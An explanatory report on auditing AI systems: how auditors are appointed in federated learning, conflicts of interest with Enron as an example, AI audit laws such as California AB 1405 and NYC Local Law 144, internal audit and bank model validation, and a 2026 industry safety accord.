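The aggregator applies these weights exactly, so every predicate that tests whether it followed the specification passes. The other cities want an auditor who will ask whether the weights are justified, but City A would prefer one who won't, so whether the audit examines the weights depends on who appoints the auditor.

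| Rule | What A can do | What the other cities can do |
|---|---|---|
| The lead appoints | Choose an auditor who only checks that the aggregator used the prescribed weights | Refuse the specification or leave |
| A majority appoints | Get its candidate through with two allies | Appoint a critical auditor with three votes, even if A objects |
| All five must agree | Reject every critical candidate | Reject A's candidate, each city on its own |

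Under majority rule, A can use the specification to win votes. If A changes the weights to 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 per cent, B and C keep the 20 per cent they would have under an equal split, so they have little reason to object. A, B and C can then appoint a lenient auditor by three votes to two, which disadvantages D and E.

*Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025) describes how some consortia give members votes in proportion to their data. If A held 40 per cent of the texts and the others 15 per cent each, A would need only one ally for a majority.

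Unanimity protects D and E from being outvoted, but the result depends on what happens if the cities can't agree. If training can start without an auditor, A can reject every candidate. If training can't start without one, any city can hold up the project until it gets a concession.

Under all three rules, a city can refuse to take part, because Baracaldo and colleagues require each party's explicit consent to the specification. The option to refuse gives a city less leverage as the consortium grows. Barbereau and colleagues note that each new participant eventually adds less to the model's accuracy, so a large consortium can more easily do without any one member.

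A better rule would combine vetoes with a random draw. The cities could list six qualified candidates, let each city strike one, and draw lots among the rest. At least one candidate always remains, so no city can block the appointment, and A can remove only one critical auditor. The cities would also have to share the fee and prevent A from dismissing the auditor on its own. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* recommends a written agreement at the outset on matters such as intellectual property, changes to the code and withdrawal. The rule for appointing the auditor should go in the same agreement, because the cities are more likely to accept a fair procedure before they know whom it will hurt.

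The auditor also needs a standard for judging the weights. A useful one, suggested by the blood test study, is that no member should receive a worse model than it could have trained alone. City D could test this on its own texts without showing them to anyone, although the cities would have to agree on a measure first.

### When privacy hides the evidence

City A's extra weight was visible in the specification, but a common privacy method would let A give itself more influence without anyone noticing.

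A city's replies can reveal something about its residents' letters, so many federations use secure aggregation, which lets the aggregator compute the total of all replies without learning any single one. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The aggregator can add up encrypted replies without decrypting them, or the parties can jointly calculate the total while keeping each contribution secret.

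One version of the joint calculation uses random numbers as masks. Each pair of cities agrees on a secret number, which one city adds to its reply and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B agree on 40, A and C on 7, and B and C on 12. For a single number in the model, three cities would send the following messages:

| City | True reply | Masks | Message to the aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | + 40 + 7 | 49 |
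| B | 5 | − 40 + 12 | −23 |
| C | −1 | − 7 − 12 | −20 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The masks cancel out, so the aggregator gets the correct total of 6 but can't work out any city's reply. If A triples its reply from 2 to 6, the total rises to 10, and the aggregator can't tell which city caused the increase. It also can't run Krum on these messages, because Krum compares individual replies.

This conflicts with the 2022 framework, in which the aggregator logs every reply it uses. Baracaldo and colleagues leave the trade-off between privacy and transparency to future research. The BloodCounts! team designed its platform to work with secure aggregation but has not yet tested the two together, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

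One compromise is to let the auditor see a few replies afterward. Each city logs hashes of its true reply and its masks before it sends the masked message. The auditor then picks a city at random, say A, and B and C reveal the masks they shared with A. Subtracting 40 and 7 from A's message of 49 gives 2, which should match the reply A logged. If A tripled its reply, the auditor gets 6 and can replay A's training on A's premises to see whether 6 is right. B's and C's individual replies stay hidden because the mask between them remains secret, although the auditor learns their total.

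In a five-city project with ten rounds, an auditor who opens one random reply per round has an 89 per cent chance of picking A at least once. That would probably be enough to catch A if it cheated in every round. If A cheated in only one round, the auditor has a 20 per cent chance of opening the reply in question.

Each member can also run the checks where the evidence is. *FedReady* (2026) starts from the principle that a server "cannot verify a predicate over evidence it cannot see". Software at each site checks whether the local data are suitable and sends the server only an approved summary. In a test with 39 simulated sites holding retinal data, the software screened out 17 unsuitable candidates without sending raw evidence to the server. This works well against mistakes, but a dishonest member might tamper with the software on its own computers.

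Trusted hardware could reduce that risk. If the members trust the chip maker, a protected processor could read all the replies, run Krum and release only the new model and the results of the predicates.

The members could also let someone other than the aggregator see the evidence. *Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes an independent verifier, whose findings determine whether the system accepts an update, reduces its weight or sets it aside. The system logs these decisions and the weights it used, which would expose a lead that gave itself 40 per cent. But members still have to trust the verifier with evidence about their updates. Barbereau and colleagues suggest that when banks train a fraud detector together, a financial regulator could oversee the training, since it has no stake in the model. The banks might hesitate because the regulator could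 learn things it would want to investigate.

For the five cities, opening random replies is probably the best choice. It requires no special hardware and keeps most replies secret, and an auditor who visits the cities to replay their training could open the replies on the same trip.

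## Can a consulting firm specify models and audit them?

A consulting firm can specify models and audit them, but it should not do both for the same model. Suppose the five German cities hire a firm that understands federated learning. The firm could specify the classifier, audit one that somebody else designed, audit its own design, or audit the classifier while advising the cities on something else, such as payroll software.

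| The firm's work | Does it review its own work? | Commercial interest in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Specifies the classifier and leaves the audit to others | No | Wants a pass but does not decide on it |
| Audits a classifier it had no part in | No | Wants the cities to hire it again as auditor |
| Audits a classifier it helped to specify | Yes | Wants its design to look good, and wants more work |
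| Audits the classifier and sells the cities payroll advice | No | Could lose the payroll contract as well as the next audit |

If the firm chose Krum and then audits the training, it may have to report that its own choice made equal contributions from the cities almost impossible. It may be reluctant to write this, or may not notice the conflict because it still finds the choice sensible. Sending a different team to do the audit makes the conflict easier to notice but does little to reduce the reluctance to report it, because both teams work for the same partners.

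The payroll advice gives the auditor more to lose from an unwelcome report, though it creates no blind spot. In the earlier example, the auditor had 200,000 euros to gain from a false pass and 1,000,000 to lose if exposed, so a 20 per cent chance of exposure was enough to keep it honest. If the cities could also cancel 300,000 euros of payroll work, the necessary chance would rise to 50 per cent.

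An auditor can end up reviewing its own work without planning to. It might find that the cities label broken street lamps inconsistently, sell them a new labelling guide, and return a year later to audit the labels. A firm with no link to the cities can also have a conflict of interest. If it sells its own classifiers, it gains when a rival's classifier fails, and failing a classifier unfairly is as misleading as passing one unfairly.

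### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Accountants have dealt with these conflicts for decades, and their best-known failure involved both kinds of conflict. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. It had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, so its auditors were partly relying on checks by their own colleagues.

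*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, cites Andersen as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. Andersen did collapse in 2002, after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice by shredding Enron documents. But the danger of collapse had not kept the audits honest. The $52 million from Enron was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had no good reason to risk its existence for one client. The partners in Houston had a better reason, because Enron was central to their careers, so they gained b while others would bear most of L.

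The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars the auditor of an American public company from selling that company bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, internal auditing and several other services. The auditor may sell it tax advice if the company's audit committee, a group of board members, approves in advance. The lead audit partner must hand the audit over to another partner after five years. An audit firm also cannot audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that audit for the firm during the previous year.

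Most of the banned services would have the auditor examine its own work. Designing a client's accounting software and then auditing the figures it produces is much like writing a training specification and then auditing the training. The act restricts purely commercial ties less. Even under a complete ban on other services, Andersen would still have risked losing $25 million a year in audit fees by auditing honestly.

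### Does selling both services make audits worse?

The evidence from accounting is mixed. In 2001, American companies began to publish what they paid their auditors for non-audit services, which let researchers compare companies that bought a lot of these services with companies that bought little.

Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson reported in 2002 that companies buying relatively more of these services were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts and made larger discretionary accounting adjustments, which managers can use to move profits between years. A year later, Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew used different measures of fees and adjustments and concluded that the evidence did not show a loss of independence.

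Other researchers studied decisions that hurt the client more directly. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam found no significant link between an auditor's fees for other services and its willingness to warn investors that a financially distressed client may not survive. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz studied restatements, in which a company admits that earlier accounts were wrong. They found no consistent link with fees for designing information systems or for internal auditing, two services that Congress had banned. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax advice had fewer restatements, while those that paid more for unspecified other services had more.

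The tax result fits Bonsall's explanation for credit ratings, that a closer relationship brings better information. An auditor who also prepares a client's tax return may find errors that another auditor would miss. However, none of these researchers could assign consulting contracts at random, so the result may arise because well-run companies both buy more tax advice and make fewer mistakes. Past fees may also be a poor measure of temptation, since an auditor may be lenient to win a future contract.

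These findings are evidence against assuming that every consultant's audit is worthless, but they are weaker support for letting AI auditors sell whatever other services they like. Accountants apply detailed standards, and investors may sue when the accounts turn out to be wrong. AI auditors often have no agreed standard to apply and little chance of having their errors exposed, so a conflict of interest that does little harm in accounting could do more in AI.

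### The rules for AI auditors

Four sets of rules or proposals for AI auditors treat consultants differently. California's AB 1405, whose enacted text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out such an audit must be registered. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), with the city's later regulations, covers audits of automated hiring tools.

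ISO/IEC 42006 is a 2025 international standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to run its AI work. Its impartiality rules build on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft, would require the largest AI developers to hire federally licensed auditors.

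| Subject | AB 1405 | Local Law 144 | ISO/IEC 42006, with 17021-1 | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior involvement | The auditor may not evaluate its own work. Staff who had a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months may not take part | Nobody who is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool may audit it | The certifier may not sell advice on management systems. Staff who advised the client normally wait two years | The government would write the rules |
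| Financial interest | Banned if one would reasonably expect it to impair independence; a reasonable audit fee is allowed | No direct or material indirect interest in the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit | The certifier must identify financial pressures and keep them from affecting its decisions | The auditor must show independence from the AI industry |
| Pay tied to results | No specific clause | No specific clause | Falls under the general duty to control financial pressure | The government would write the rules |
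| Later employment | No job talks during the audit; a job afterwards is allowed | No employment relationship during the audit; nothing about afterwards | Falls under the general duty to manage threats to impartiality | The government would write the rules |
| Disclosure | The state publishes the auditor's details and procedures; the client gets the report | The employer publishes a summary of the results, but need not name the auditor | The certifier publishes its policy on impartiality | The auditor reports its funding to the government and signs that it has no conflicts |

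AB 1405 and Local Law 144 both bar the consultant who specified a model from auditing it. AB 1405 bars auditors from checking their "own work" and gives as examples anything they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the client. A firm that only recommended Krum might argue that the cities did the designing, but this may well fail because the listed verbs are only examples. The ban applies to the registered auditor, which can be a whole firm, so a firm can't avoid it by sending a second team.

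Local Law 144 is stricter about past work, since its ban has no time limit, but narrower in subject, since it concerns the auditor's involvement with the hiring tool. A firm that had redesigned an employer's whole recruitment process could still audit the tool if it had never worked on the tool itself.

Payroll advice is a harder case. AB 1405 lets an auditor sell other services unless the relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, so someone has to decide whether 300,000 euros of payroll work would. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) records an earlier version that banned any financial interest in the client apart from the audit fee and kept auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The legislature loosened both rules before passing the bill, but added the ban on self-review.

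That leaves a gap for Bak-Coleman's hypothetical evaluator. Under the enacted law, he can't discuss a job with the company during the audit, but he can start talks the day after and may audit with that in mind. The earlier 12-month wait would have made the prospect of a job less valuable. Illinois has the clearest rule on pay because its law forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. In California, such a fee would probably fail the general test of independence, but the company and its auditor could dispute that.

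Under AB 1405, licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules count as meeting the law's independence standards, so they don't have to obey two codes at once. The answer to the payroll question may therefore differ between an accounting firm and a small company that only audits AI.

### When the auditor recommends the remedy

Some of these rules themselves create a mild form of self-review. AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency. The federal draft goes further by having the auditor recommend corrective actions and then sign an opinion on whether the developer's response was good enough. At the next audit, six months later, the auditor would judge the results of its own advice.

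Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, an auditor may point out an opportunity for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution. In the cities' project, the auditor could report that the classifier misroutes learners' texts more often than fluent speakers' texts and that the specification sets no limit on this gap, but the auditor could not write new training code for the cities.

This line makes sense for the auditor's earlier task of listing predicates it would add. If the auditor says only that a comparison between groups is missing, the owner still decides how to make the groups' error rates similar. If the auditor also writes the correction, someone else should check whether it worked. A small client loses something by keeping to this line, because the person who found the problem often has the best idea of how to solve it.

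The federal draft would also lower L, what a careless auditor has to lose. It would protect a licensed auditor from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had audited, unless a victim could show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. L would not fall to zero, because the government could still revoke the auditor's licence, including when the models it approved turned out to have too little protection. But a regulator that depends on a few auditors may hesitate to do so.

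### What happened in New York

Local Law 144's rule on independent auditors has been in force since July 2023, long enough to see how it works in practice. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted the required notices for job applicants.

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the software's score the same weight as a CV, and then publish nothing. Outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that uses no covered tool from one that ignores the law.

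For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for published audits. They found 116 in 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Eleven auditors produced them, and three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, accounted for 56 per cent of the reports.

Many audits revealed little about how a particular employer's tool treated people. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. Some of these relied on scores from a random number generator, which can't show whether the real tool is biased. Employers could also use an audit based on data pooled from several companies, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit.

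Missing data was a more general problem, because 83 per cent of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the city's own illustration of an audit, 170 of 390 Black applicants pass the screening, compared with 412 of 797 white applicants, so the impact ratio is 0.84. Another 250 applicants have an unknown sex or race. If all 250 were rejected Black applicants, the pass rate for Black applicants would be 170/640, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.51.

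As a rule of thumb, American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. When Gerchick and colleagues made the same extreme assumption for each group in turn, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent. So the missing data could hide serious differences, though the worst case is unlikely.

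More than half of the audits contained at least one unfavorable result, a ratio below 0.8. But the law doesn't set a passing score, and an auditor may find it easier to report a bad number when it has few consequences. One auditor did issue passes, including for tools with no demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool, though an employer whose tool failed might have stopped using it and then had nothing to publish.

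The researchers found both a 2023 and a 2024 report in 13 cases, and in almost all of them the same auditor produced both. Local Law 144 does not require a change of auditor.

In late 2023, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues from the Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. They concluded in *Auditing Work* that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble getting data and worried that the law's vague terms would help less careful competitors select favourable evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law permits one form of such selection, because an employer may leave out certain periods of data if it discloses the choice.

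### The state checks the city

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints.

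*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. An employer that published a poor audit was therefore easier to find than one that published nothing.

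Each day of using a tool without an audit is a separate violation, with a maximum fine of $500 for the first and $1,500 for each later one. An employer that did this for 250 days could owe up to $374,000. But fines that almost nobody has to pay do little to deter employers, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. The fines are also for breaches of employers' duties, so an auditor that fills a report with random numbers risks mainly its reputation.

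The law may still have changed some behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even without enforcement. Whether that helped job applicants depends on how those employers selected candidates without the tools.

None of this research shows that consultants audited their own hiring tools, which the city's rule forbids. The independence rule may have worked, even though vague coverage, poor data and weak enforcement undermined the audits. But it doesn't clearly address some related conflicts. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software from their company, Eticas.ai, that helps employers comply with the law. If an employer used an audit firm's software to prepare its figures and then hired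 the same firm to audit them, the firm would be reviewing its own calculations. The ban on prior involvement might not apply, because the firm would not have developed the hiring tool.

### A paid audit with safeguards

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) shows how a client can pay for an audit without controlling it. Pymetrics, a company that used computer games to screen job candidates, paid for an audit by computer scientists from Northeastern University and gave them access to its code and data. The auditors had not designed the screening software.

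The two sides agreed before the audit began that payment would not depend on the result and that the academics could publish what they found. The right to publish avoided a problem that METR later faced at OpenAI, which could redact parts of the investigators' report. Academics also depend less on audit contracts than a consulting firm does, although they may want access to the next company.

The auditors mainly checked whether pymetrics had correctly implemented its own safeguard, a test that a new screening model has to pass before a client can use it. The test applies the same 0.8 rule of thumb. The auditors also examined whether staff could bypass the test, by mistake or on purpose. They concluded that the software did what the company said it did.

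The audit checked whether the software conformed to criteria taken mostly from the company's own promise. It did not establish that the games identify good employees, since a tool can select men and women at equal rates and still choose badly among both. Four people from pymetrics, including its co-founder Frida Polli, wrote the published account with the four from Northeastern. The pymetrics group could explain the software better than anyone else, but a reader can't easily tell how the joint writing affected the tone. A separate report signed only by the auditors would have been more convincing.

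This cooperative audit shows that one contract can cover access, payment and the right to publish. The five cities could copy those terms at almost no cost. A single audit can't show how often such arrangements work, though, especially as a company that expects to fail is unlikely to volunteer.

### Would strict bans leave too few auditors?

Opponents of audit laws often say that qualified AI auditors barely exist. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, argued against AB 1405 that the field was immature and short of standards, professional rules and resources, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Bramwell's column on Illinois's law, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), similarly describes a profession "that does not exist". If auditors are that scarce, a strict ban on conflicts of interest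 could exclude some of the few people who know enough, since a firm usually learns how AI systems work by helping to build them.

How much the ban limits the choice of auditors depends on whether it bars a firm from auditing only the developers it has advised or the whole industry. Suppose there are five qualified audit firms and six large developers, and each firm has a one-in-two chance of having advised each developer. If the law only stops a firm from auditing developers it has advised, a given developer has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one eligible auditor, but there is a 17 per cent chance that at least one of the six finds none.

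If the law instead requires an auditor to have advised none of the six, each firm qualifies with a probability of 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the five qualifies is below 8 per cent. The federal draft refers to independence from "the artificial intelligence industry", so the officials who wrote its detailed rules would have to interpret that phrase carefully. An industry-wide ban would remove some conflicts that a narrower ban would not, such as an auditor's wish to win work from the client's competitors, but it could leave nobody to do the audits.

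A time limit makes it much easier for developers to find an auditor under the narrower ban. If only one firm in four had advised a given developer during the past two years, the chance of that developer finding no auditor would fall to about 0.1 per cent. Many consulting contracts end within two years, but a firm's staff may still remember designing the system. The ban on auditing one's own design should therefore last as long as the design is in use, and the two-year limit should apply to other advice.

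The number of auditors will also change. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that supported AB 1405, told the California committee that people enter new markets to fill gaps and that a public register would help companies find auditors. California's start date gives firms more than two years to prepare. Virginia has asked a state commission to study how to license AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition, which also campaigns for such laws. Accountants could quickly add many more auditors, but large accounting firms also sell a lot of consulting, so they would bring more commercial ties.

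Weak rules can also reduce the supply of good auditors. A careful auditor needs more hours than one who invents test scores, so has to charge more. If clients can't tell the two apart, they will tend to choose the cheaper one. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. He has a commercial interest in stronger rules, but Gujarat's old system gives his argument some support, since plants there paid less for an audit than a proper one cost.

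If the five cities could find only one firm that understood federated learning, they should probably hire it to write the specification and look for an auditor elsewhere. Choosing the model, the fusion algorithm and the predicates takes more specialised knowledge than replaying ten short rounds of training. A university group could agree on its payment and right to publish beforehand, do the replay, and ask the consultants to explain anything it didn't understand.

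## Can an internal compliance team act as the auditor?

The 2022 framework allows an internal auditor, so a company that trains a model alone can use its compliance team, which costs less than hiring a university or a consulting firm. The team can read the training logs on the day the software writes them, and it knows which engineer to ask about a strange entry. But employees may find it hard to report a failure that their managers don't want to hear about.

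Suppose a company's specification forbids training on customers' private messages. A week before release, a compliance officer finds some in a training dataset. Retraining would take two months. Whether she reports it may depend on who hired her, who sets her pay, who can dismiss her and who reads her reports. It also matters whether anyone can stop the release, and whether she approved the dataset herself.

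### Who can dismiss the auditor?

Internal auditors already have rules on most of these points. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's worldwide association, sets them out in its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which give the head of internal audit a much stronger position than a typical compliance officer has.

| Question | Typical compliance officer | Head of internal audit under the standards |
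|---|---|---|
| Who hires and dismisses? | An executive | The board must authorise both |
| Who sets the pay? | An executive | Senior management, with input from the board |
| Who gets the findings? | The chief lawyer or chief executive, and sometimes the board | The board directly, including in meetings without managers |
| May the auditor have worked on the specification? | Often advised on it | Not if responsible for the activity in the past 12 months |
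| Can the auditor stop a release? | Sometimes, if the company requires the team's approval | No, but the auditor can take the matter to the board |

The earlier rule, that honesty is the better choice if p ≥ b/L, shows why it matters so much who can dismiss the officer. Suppose she would lose a 20,000-euro bonus if the release slipped, and reporting the problem carries a 10 per cent risk of losing a job worth 300,000 euros to her. Keeping quiet then saves her 50,000 euros on average (b). If she would lose the same job for a cover-up (L), the chance of discovery (p) must be at least one in six to keep her honest. If only the board could dismiss her, the risk from reporting might fall to 1 per cent. If she also had no bonus tied to the release, b would be 3,000 euros, and a 1 per cent chance of discovery would be enough.

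Pay can also encourage auditors to report too much. The IIA warns against judging auditors mainly by what the audited managers think of them, but also against judging them by how many findings they produce, because that would reward them for reporting trivia.

It is better for the compliance team to have the power to hold a release, and for internal audit to check how the team uses it. Internal audit is more independent, but it should not have this power itself, because an auditor who approves releases is helping to run the company and would have to judge her own approvals at the next audit. This arrangement works only if the board is willing to act when internal audit reports that the team approved a release it should have stopped.

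The 12-month rule is a minimum, and under the standards, doubts about an auditor's objectivity can last longer. If the auditor wrote a training specification, those doubts should last as long as the company uses it, whether the auditor is an employee or an outside consultant.

### Three lines

The IIA also publishes the three lines model, a common way of dividing these jobs. The first line makes the product and manages its risks. In an AI company, this line consists of the researchers, engineers and their managers. The second line advises, monitors and challenges the first on risk. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and answers to the board. Outside auditors are not one of the three lines.

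Compliance normally belongs to the second line. The IIA describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", even if they report to the board, because their advice is part of how management makes decisions. Schuett (2022) adds in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that a compliance team belongs to the first line if it is responsible for ensuring compliance, and to the second only if it supports others without deciding anything.

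In the example, the engineers would train the model and the compliance officer would compare their logs with the specification. Internal audit would then repeat some of her checks and ask what happened to the problems she reported. Under the 2022 definitions she is an auditor because she verifies how the training went, but an internal auditor would call her work monitoring.

Small organisations often can't afford both functions and ask the head of internal audit to run compliance as well. Under the IIA's standards, an independent third party must then audit compliance. If the arrangement is temporary, the third party must continue for 12 months after it ends. These rules would apply to a small city with one employee for both jobs.

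The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. Schuett cites a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88 per cent of whom said their organisation used it. He found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence that internal audit on its own does. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units, though the audit may simply have made them feel safer.

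Several lines of defence may also rely on each other, and critics add that a second line may not realise it sees only what the first chooses to show it.

In 2022, Schuett thought that large technology companies already had internal auditors who paid too little attention to AI's risks to society, while medium-sized AI laboratories usually had none. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he argues that an internal audit team could tell the board about ineffective safeguards and give whistleblowers someone to contact. He also warns that senior management can capture the team, and that its value depends on whether the individual auditors can recognise a bad practice.

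### An audit before launch

Raji and colleagues set out a procedure for internal teams that begins before there is a model to test. It has five stages.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the system is for, whom it could harm and which principles it should meet | The product team supplies its principles and product requirements; the auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment |
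| Mapping | Interview the people involved and begin a list of possible failures | Map of who did what, overview of the system, review of its design history, report on the interviews |
| Artifact collection | Check that the necessary records exist | The auditors' checklist; model cards on how the model performs for different groups; datasheets on where the data came from |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results; a chart rating each risk by likelihood and severity |
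| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend what to do | Updated risk analysis, a plan for remedies, a file of the design history and a summary report |

"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" illustrates internal auditing with an invented consulting firm and two invented clients. One client wants software that takes a picture in a photo booth when the customer smiles. In the mapping stage, the auditors find that this seemingly harmless software may fail people with autism or people from cultures with other customs about smiling in photographs. They might recommend more varied training data and leaving the automatic trigger off unless the customer chooses it. The other client wants to screen families for child abuse. A missed case could end in a child's death, and a false alarm could separate a family, so the firm might delay or cancel the project.

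The cities' classifier would have benefited most from scoping. If an auditor had asked whom the system could harm before the owner wrote the predicates, the auditor might have thought of residents still learning German. The cities could then have collected more than 40 test texts from learners and set a limit on the difference in error rates.

Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and that an audit can become a way to manage the organisation's reputation. They present internal audits as only one part of a wider system of checks. They also do not settle how equally a system must perform across groups, or how a company should choose which systems to audit.

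The procedure could lead auditors to review their own work, because they may write missing records themselves and plan remedies with the engineers. Both clients are invented, so the paper shows how the procedure works but not how often it would change a real company's decision.

### What banks learned from checking their own models

Banks have much more experience of checking models internally than AI companies do. They use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose, and US supervisors have published guidance on validating such models since at least 2000. The validator is usually a bank employee who examines a model a colleague developed.

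The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) was the main text for 15 years. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective, informed people who can get a model changed. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which keeps effective challenge but is less specific about who should provide it.

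| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally staff who neither developed nor use the model and have no stake in the result | People with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation |
| Separate teams | Validation needs a degree of independence from development and use | The rigour of the review matters, rather than the organisational structure |
| Validation by developers | Allowed, if an independent party reviews it critically and does further checks | No specific rule |
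| How often | A review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Outside the guidance |

Supervisors now formally require very little of validators. The 2026 guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also gives internal audit the separate job of judging whether validation is rigorous, rather than repeating it.

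Excluding generative AI leaves out the systems most like the leading AI companies' models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

A failure at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 shows why an internal review must be rigorous as well as separate from the team it checks. One of the bank's investment units had made large bets on credit derivatives and exceeded its risk limit. The unit developed a new model of how much it might lose on a bad day. A separate review group approved the model in January, and the unit's estimated risk fell by about half. The bank later lost about $6 billion on the bets.

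The bank's own inquiry found that an analyst ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of its old and new values, but it divided by their sum instead. For a rate that rises from 2 to 3 per cent, the correct result is 1/2.5, or 40 per cent, but the spreadsheet gave 1/5, or 20 per cent. The error made prices look about half as volatile as they were. The inquiry also found that the unit had pressed for a quick approval, and that the pressure may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook problems they had noticed.

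These reviewers had not built the model, so they were separate from its developers in the simplest sense, but they apparently lacked the authority to make a powerful unit wait. The case supports the regulators' view that separate teams don't guarantee a good review. It is not a reason to drop the separation, since the analyst who made the error was even less likely to find it. It also doesn't show how often validation fails, because banks have little reason to announce that their validators stopped a bad model before anyone used it.

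### Who reports to whom at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, describes the company's internal review. Staff test a new model for dangerous capabilities and report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees from different parts of the company. The group assesses the evidence and recommends safeguards to the company's leadership. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to release the model. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

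The company's leaders appoint the compliance team and can decide without it, so it can't block a release. It belongs to the second line of defense, and its influence depends on how far the chief executive listens. The board can stop a release, but it needs information that doesn't pass through the chief executive first. An internal audit team that reports directly to the board committee could provide it.

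### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that promises an arrangement of this kind. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The accord has four layers: internal controls, internal monitoring of those controls, assessment by an outside auditor, and oversight by the board. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the "independent external auditor" is to assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board will evaluate both the internal and external auditors' reports. This is close to the three lines model with an outside auditor added, and it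 would put the internal auditors' reports before a body that ranks above the chief executive.

The steps in the accord are all voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the text leaves open whether to turn the steps into law later. Each company arranges its own audits under the accord, although Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A company could hardly let a competitor inspect its models without giving away trade secrets.

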